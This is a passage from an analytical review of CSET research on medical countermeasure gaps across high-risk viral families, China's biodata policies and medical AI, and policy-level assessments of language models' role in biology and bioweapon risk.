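| Picornaviridae (polio, hepatitis A) | Products for polio and hepatitis A | Common-cold rhinoviruses, enterovirus D68 |
| Pneumoviridae (RSV) | One antibody, for high-risk infants | An RSV vaccine |
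| Poxviridae (smallpox, mpox) | Smallpox vaccines and drugs, an antibody for vaccine complications | Cowpox |

The national total of 43 products makes the country look better prepared than it was. Three of the seven virus families had only six products between them, and the other four had 37. At least nine of those 37 were seasonal flu vaccines, so more than a fifth of the national total protected against the same few strains. One of the four coronavirus products, baricitinib, calms the patient's immune response rather than attacking the virus.

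The report wrongly lists mpox as having no approved countermeasure and describes the Jynneos vaccine as available under an emergency authorisation. The FDA had approved Jynneos against both smallpox and mpox in 2019, and the 2022 authorisation expanded how doctors could give it and to whom. The FDA also filled one of the gaps in the report's table when it approved the first RSV vaccine in May 2023, a month after the report came out.

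### Where companies make them

The team found that 47 per cent of the products had at least one American manufacturing site and that another 30 per cent were made only abroad. These shares correspond to 20 and 13 of the 43 products. The team apparently could not determine where the other ten were made, so the foreign-only share could be anywhere from 30 to 53 per cent.

Twenty-two of the products (51 per cent) each had a single manufacturing site, where one fire, flood or contamination problem could stop the entire supply. All these figures describe the last stage of manufacturing, when a company puts a medicine into its final form. The team did not trace the active ingredients, so even a product finished in America might depend on a foreign chemical plant.

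### The case for government intervention

Companies normally develop drugs they expect to sell. A treatment for a virus that hasn't emerged has no customers and may never have any. An outbreak creates plenty of demand, but by then it is too late to start developing the drug. Schuerger and colleagues conclude that the government should treat these products as a matter of national security and pay for them in advance. Experts whom GAO consulted also thought market forces alone were unlikely to produce enough antiviral drugs, according to HSToday.

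The report makes five recommendations:

1. Include the seven families in national pandemic strategies.
2. Fund research and trials on them before an emergency, by continuing and expanding programmes such as the Antiviral Program for Pandemics, which began in 2021.
3. Create a market, for instance by guaranteeing purchases for the national stockpile or by paying companies a subscription whether or not anyone uses the drug.
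4. Bring manufacturing to the United States.
5. Spread the manufacturing of each product over several sites.

Part of the third recommendation is to take candidate medicines through early clinical trials and then pause development until an outbreak. This saves money because late trials and building large factories are the expensive stages. Those stages would then have to be completed during a crisis, so the country would have a head start but not a finished medicine.

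The fourth and fifth recommendations can conflict. If a company closes its only plant, in Ireland, and opens one in Ohio, production moves to the United States but still depends on a single site. A second plant in Ireland would provide a backup without moving any production to the United States. The paper doesn't specify which to choose if the budget covers only one. The backup would help more in a local disaster, and the American plant would help more during an export ban.

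The recommendations also don't include a cost estimate. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *High-Risk Viral Families Medical Countermeasure Program* estimates that ending a pandemic like Covid-19 one month earlier would save the United States about $500 billion. A programme costing $1 billion a year for 20 years would pay for itself if it had a 4 per cent chance of ending such a pandemic a month earlier, since 4 per cent of $500 billion is $20 billion. The programme's cost and probability of success are invented, but the calculation shows why a programme can be worthwhile even if most of its products are never used.

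### Other lists and later programmes

The family approach predates CSET's work. NIH's $3.2 billion Antiviral Program for Pandemics had already chosen viral families in 2021. NIH's infectious disease institute also held a workshop on "prototype" viruses from ten families, as the UNMC Global Center for Health Security (2023) describes. The later spread of the idea shows that others shared CSET's view, but it isn't evidence of CSET's influence.

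Organisations that accept the idea still disagree about which viral families to include. Johns Hopkins lists six on its programme page, all of CSET's seven except RSV's family. A later briefing, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Development of Medical Countermeasures Against the Most Dangerous Future Viral Threats* (2025), also lists six, but includes RSV's family and omits the poxviruses. The close match with CSET's list is unsurprising, given Adalja's part in both.

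The European Commission's *Comprehensive 2025 Health Threat Prioritisation Assessment for medical countermeasures* (2026) lists 12 families, including all of CSET's seven except adenoviruses and RSV's family. Most of the families it adds, including those of dengue, Ebola and Lassa fever, spread through mosquitoes, ticks, rodents or direct contact. The Commission considered severe regional epidemics as well as pandemics, and it took climate change into account. In April 2026 WHO and its partners published research plans for ten viral families and a group of bacteria, according to WHO's *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* (2026).

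CEPI (2026) bases its 2027–2031 strategy on virus families. It plans to build shared knowledge on nine of them, take four new "exemplar" vaccines into at least the first phase of human trials, and bring a Lassa vaccine to its first licence. For each family, researchers will collect genetic sequences and use AI to help design antigens, the parts of a vaccine that provoke an immune response. They will test some of the designs in the laboratory and turn a smaller number into trial vaccines. If a new virus in the family appears, they can start from the closest design. CEPI also intends to prepare for viruses designed with AI.

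This resembles CSET's proposal to develop candidates early and then wait, but the priorities differ. Of CSET's seven virus families, CEPI lists those of the coronaviruses, measles and smallpox among its current investments. The influenza and polio families are outside its planned scope, though it may add the influenza family if it raises enough money. If the US government relied on CEPI, it would still have to cover the influenza family, which caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

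Federal decisions in 2025 mostly went against the report's advice. In March NIH terminated its grants to the antiviral drug discovery centres set up under the Antiviral Program for Pandemics. In May the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled Moderna's contract for a pandemic flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying it would move the money to other vaccine technologies. The loss of mRNA work matters particularly for Disease X because developers can quickly redirect these vaccines to a new target. According to CEPI, the first mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 took just under a year to reach authorisation, and versions for new strains took as little as two to three months.

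The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that pays for late-stage work on countermeasures, had by then published a method for assessing viral threats, described in *A Framework for Assessing Viral Pathogens* (2025). But BARDA had no programme dedicated to high-risk viral families. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted this that April when it asked Congress to create one.

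Few new antivirals are in development. In May 2026 the INTREPID Alliance, a group of drug companies, reported that new small-molecule antivirals were in clinical trials for only six of 14 high-risk viral families, according to AAP's *New Data Show Gaps in Antiviral Pipeline Against High-Risk Viral Threats*. It found none at any stage of development for adenoviruses. The alliance stands to benefit from public funding for such drugs, and its figures don't measure how much the cuts contributed to the shortage, since these viruses had attracted little commercial investment long before 2025.

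## Biological data, medical AI and language models in biology

AI may speed up the search for drugs like these, but developers need biological data to train it. In *China and Medical AI*, Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024) argue that China's policies on such data could give the country an economic lead in medical AI (AI used for human health). They use "biodata" to mean genetic sequences, chemical changes that switch genes on or off, protein structures, medical images and patient records. They acknowledge the security and ethical questions but focus on the economic ones.

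### From hospital records to products

The argument starts from the scarcity of good patient data. An algorithm that finds tumours in lung scans, or predicts which patients a drug will help, has to learn from data on many earlier patients, so a country with more of this data should be able to build better tools.

China collects biodata on a very large scale. National plans require hospitals to digitise and standardise their records so that developers can combine data from different places. In 2016 China began a 15-year, $9.2 billion precision medicine programme, under which it plans to sequence more than 100 million human genomes. Some of the collection is coercive. Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that Chinese authorities had taken DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from millions of people without informed consent. In 2021 two journals retracted papers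 in which Chinese government laboratories had used DNA from Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

The sequencing company BGI, whose military ties Schuerger had raised in her testimony, shows how closely the state and private business work together. BGI runs the government-owned China National GeneBank, which holds more than 10 million genetic samples. *Lab Leader, Market Ascender* (Brown and Groenewegen-Lau, 2025) reports that in 2010 BGI used a loan of 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) from the state-owned China Development Bank to buy 128 sequencing machines from the American company Illumina. It later bought Complete Genomics, a Californian sequencing company. According to press reports cited by Schuerger and colleagues, BGI shared data from some of its prenatal tests, including tests done abroad, with the gene bank.

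Foreigners have trouble getting the biological data that China gathers. China's 2019 regulations on human genetic resources bar foreign organisations from collecting or storing genetic material from people in China, and require them to have a Chinese partner to use it. In 2020 the journal *Cell* published a Chinese study of lung cancer even though the researchers would not deposit their raw genetic data because of these rules. Meanwhile anyone, including a Chinese company, can use American collections such as GenBank, which holds gene sequences, and the Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures.

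The Chinese state also helps companies sell what they build. In 2022 its medical device regulator widened the range of data that developers of AI devices may use and shortened certification. One such device is Infervision's software, which checks lung CT scans for signs of cancer. Infervision says it trained the software on stored health records and added data from the first 20 Chinese hospitals to use it. Regulators in China, Europe and the United States have approved the software. According to the company's founder, China has 80,000 radiologists for 1.4 billion scans a year, which works out at about 70 scans per radiologist every working day.

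The cycle then starts again, because every hospital that uses the software produces data for the next version. Schuerger and colleagues warn that approved Chinese devices could send American patients' data to China in this way, but they don't cite a case of this happening. Approval allows Infervision to sell its software, but whether the company receives the scans depends on its contract with the hospital and on where the software runs.

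China's advantage in diagnostic AI probably comes more from standardised patient records at home than from free access to open American databases. GenBank and the Protein Data Bank contain few of the linked patient records used to train diagnostic tools. American hospitals have those records, but Schuerger and colleagues point out that American companies must negotiate for them with separate institutions, which often use incompatible formats.

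### What the count of papers can show

To compare research output, the team searched CSET's collection of scholarly literature for papers from 2010 to 2021 that contained both medical and AI keywords. Output grew steadily in both countries, and by 2021 the United States had only a narrow lead. Most of the papers were in English, so this count, like the earlier ones, probably understates China's output.

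Schuerger and colleagues acknowledge that a count of papers doesn't measure quality or influence, and that they can't tell how well China's plans have worked. They also caution against taking company statements at face value, because both the companies and the Chinese government gain from appearing successful. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, have reportedly struggled to get medical products approved.

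Schuerger and her coauthors attribute the growth in Chinese research partly to the biodata policies, but we can't tell from the number of papers whether the policies contributed. Output also grew in the United States, which had no such policies. Several of the main Chinese measures, including the 2021 personal information law and the 2022 device guidelines, came too late to have much effect on papers published by 2021.

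Sales of medical AI are a small part of the potential economic gains. The paper cites forecasts of up to $4 trillion a year for bio-based products by the end of the decade and just over $12 billion for medical AI by 2030, about 0.3 per cent as much. Its economic case therefore depends on gains that are harder to measure, such as faster drug discovery and the power to set international standards.

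### The national security version

Schuerger and Puglisi's December 2024 essay in Rolland's volume uses much of the same evidence, but it is addressed to the US Department of Defense and treats genomic data as a military concern. They note that HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, allows organisations to share anonymised samples. A genome can identify its owner even without a name, so soldiers' medical data could reach a foreign government through an ordinary laboratory test.

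Some of the facts behind this worry are well documented. The US government has certified a BGI subsidiary to test samples from American hospitals. In Xinjiang, a state programme of health checks has collected data from more than 20 million people. But the essay's claim that China does not contribute to international genetic databases is too strong, because a team in Shanghai deposited the first public genome of the Covid-19 virus in GenBank in January 2020.

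The military scenarios are mostly conjecture. Schuerger and Puglisi suggest that China could combine genomics with its surveillance systems to identify intelligence officers and get early warning of troop movements, though they concede that "the technology may not currently exist". Police can already match DNA left on a cup to a database, sometimes through a relative's record, and a foreign intelligence service could use the same method to expose an officer with a false passport. This method can't pick a soldier out of a crowd at an airport, because someone must first collect and analyse a sample. Schuerger and Puglisi also say that looser research rules might help China develop new forms of biological warfare, but they give no example of such work.

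They make four recommendations to the Department of Defense:

1. Use its purchasing to turn genomic research into practical applications.
2. Support genomic research and the manufacture of the equipment it needs.
3. Protect the genomic data of service members, their families and civilian employees.
4. Study research worldwide, and work with allies on rules and countermeasures against unethical uses.

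The third recommendation has the strongest support. Nobody can change their genome after a leak, so the precaution makes sense even if genomic tracking never works. The first two are industrial policy and don't specify what the department should buy or how much it should spend.

### Does closing the data help China?

China has plenty of data and research but does not dominate biotechnology sales, which suggests that data is not the main constraint. According to Brown and Groenewegen-Lau, China overtook the United States and the European Union in influential biotechnology papers in 2016, yet in 2024 it had only 4.8 per cent of the global biotechnology market, against 35 per cent for the United States. In medicines, they attribute much of this to price controls. China keeps drug prices low, so its most innovative companies depend on foreign partners and buyers. The pattern is similar in equipment.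 BGI's subsidiary MGI had 47 per cent of the Chinese market for DNA sequencers in 2024, while Illumina still had about 90 per cent of the American and European markets. These figures cover biotechnology in general, and medical AI may develop differently.

Closed data also causes problems for Chinese scientists, who want foreign data partly because AI models need to be tested on varied populations. Foreign institutions are less willing to share when they get little back. Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, describes a system in which one project may need separate consents for the clinical study, the handling of sensitive information, the transfer abroad and the use of genetic material. Approval under one set of rules doesn't guarantee approval under another. Thibaut also cites an April 2025 Reuters report that China's data rules had led major European research funders to pause.

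The Chinese government seems to have recognised the problem, because it has been loosening the rules. Revisions in 2023 removed most ordinary clinical data from the genetic resources regime. A draft published in May 2026 explicitly excludes clinical, imaging and protein data unless they contain genetic information, and keeps stricter review for some projects that sequence more than 500 people. Privacy law still applies to the excluded data, but most companies can export sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people a year under a standard contract or a certificate. Thibaut calls this "managed openness". International collaborations received about 85 per cent of China's human genomic permits in 2024, and American companies remained important partners.

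*China and Medical AI* therefore overstates its case when it says that the rest of the world cannot access China's data, since its own appendix mentions access through a Chinese partner. The claim is closer to the truth for large collections of genomes than for lung scans like those Infervision uses.

American data has meanwhile become less open. In February 2024 President Biden ordered limits on transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries of concern. The Justice Department's rule took effect in April 2025 and covers genomic data on more than 100 Americans, even if the data is anonymised. This narrows the gap in HIPAA that worried Schuerger and Puglisi. Also in April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China and other countries of concern from its controlled-access databases, which contain data on individual patients and research volunteers, but GenBank stayed open.

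Congress also acted against Chinese biotechnology companies. The original Biosecure Act, a bill to stop federal agencies buying from them, named BGI and others. The version that became law in December 2025 gives the White House budget office until 18 December 2026 to publish a list of companies. The ban takes effect only after the government has rewritten its contracting rules. The ban could be disruptive because, in a 2024 survey cited by Brown and Groenewegen-Lau, 79 per cent of 124 American biotechnology companies worked with manufacturers based in China.

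These limits weaken one step in the argument of *China and Medical AI*, which reviews policies only up to September 2023. They may also encourage China to collect more of its own data. CSET's *China Races to Build Record Biobank to Rival US Drugs Research* (2026), a note on a Bloomberg article, describes China building huge biobanks as access to Western databases narrows.

Keeping American data out of China doesn't make it more useful to Americans. Schuerger, Batalis and Venkatram had addressed that problem in January 2023, in CSET's *Comment to the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative*. They asked the government to build shared resources that combine genetic sequences with clinical outcomes, make them usable for American researchers, and protect them from theft and misuse. This responds more directly to China's standardised records than an export ban does, but the comment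 doesn't explain how to give many researchers access while keeping the data secure, since each additional user is another possible source of a leak.

The rest of the comment is mainly about manufacturing. The authors wanted training programmes for workers without degrees, factories that could switch between products, and data on where and in what quantities companies make medicines. They also asked for federal oversight of all research on high-containment pathogens, seven months before publishing a gain-of-function report in which they urged caution about new restrictions. The two positions are compatible, since a government can supervise more laboratories without banning additional experiments.

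### Language models in biology

In June 2023 the same three authors wrote a short article for CSET on what large language models could do for biology and medicine. A language model learns patterns in sequences of symbols, which don't have to be words. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, so a model trained on many of these lines can propose new molecules that might act on a protein involved in a disease. Researchers have also used language models to design or improve antibodies.

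In genetics, the models learn from the four letters that represent the building blocks of DNA. The human genome has more than three billion pairs of them, and a model may find patterns that people would miss. The article's example is a prize-winning model that tracked mutations in the Covid-19 virus and predicted which variants might cause concern. In precision medicine, a model could read a patient's records and help a doctor choose a treatment. Google and Microsoft were developing chatbots to answer doctors' questions, but according to the article, these were still being tested for safety and accuracy.

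The article is a fair introduction, but its examples are at very different stages of development. Using a model to propose a promising molecule is only an early step in drug development, because the molecule must still pass laboratory and clinical trials. The field has grown quickly since the article was published. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released after September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. Readers can infer little from this total about how many patients have benefited.

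The authors thought that further progress would depend on people trained in both biology and computing, on databases that reflect a diverse population, and on cheaper computing for universities.

### AI and biological weapons

The 2023 article mentions weapons in one clause, as an example of a serious risk: systems built with language models "might someday help untrained actors" make new biological or chemical weapons. Schuerger published very little else on the subject, and nothing on CSET's list of her work is mainly about AI-enabled weapons. Stephanie Batalis covered the subject more fully for CSET. Her CSET profile lists her later work, including a November 2023 *Foreign Policy* article on whether chatbots can help someone build a bioweapon.

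Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, separates planning an attack from carrying it out. A chatbot can help with planning, although much of this information is already available in scientific papers and online guides. The attacker must still obtain materials and work with them successfully. Batalis therefore recommends safeguards at several stages, including but not limited to restrictions on AI models. Better disease surveillance, for example, helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

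Hardly anyone had measured the danger when Batalis and Schuerger wrote the 2023 article. In January 2024, the US commission on emerging biotechnology still found "very little quantitative study" of whether AI tools help people create or use harmful biological agents (NSCEB, 2024). Hong and colleagues published better evidence in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits Batalis's view that physical work is a separate obstacle, but a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and companies have released much stronger models since mid-2025.

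*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) gives a more worrying assessment of one of those newer models. Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist in some form, while the higher threshold covers novel ones. This doesn't conflict with the trial, because Anthropic was assessing risk and the trial measured what novices achieved with older models. But for known weapons, at least one leading developer now treats as current a risk that Schuerger and her co-authors had placed in the future.
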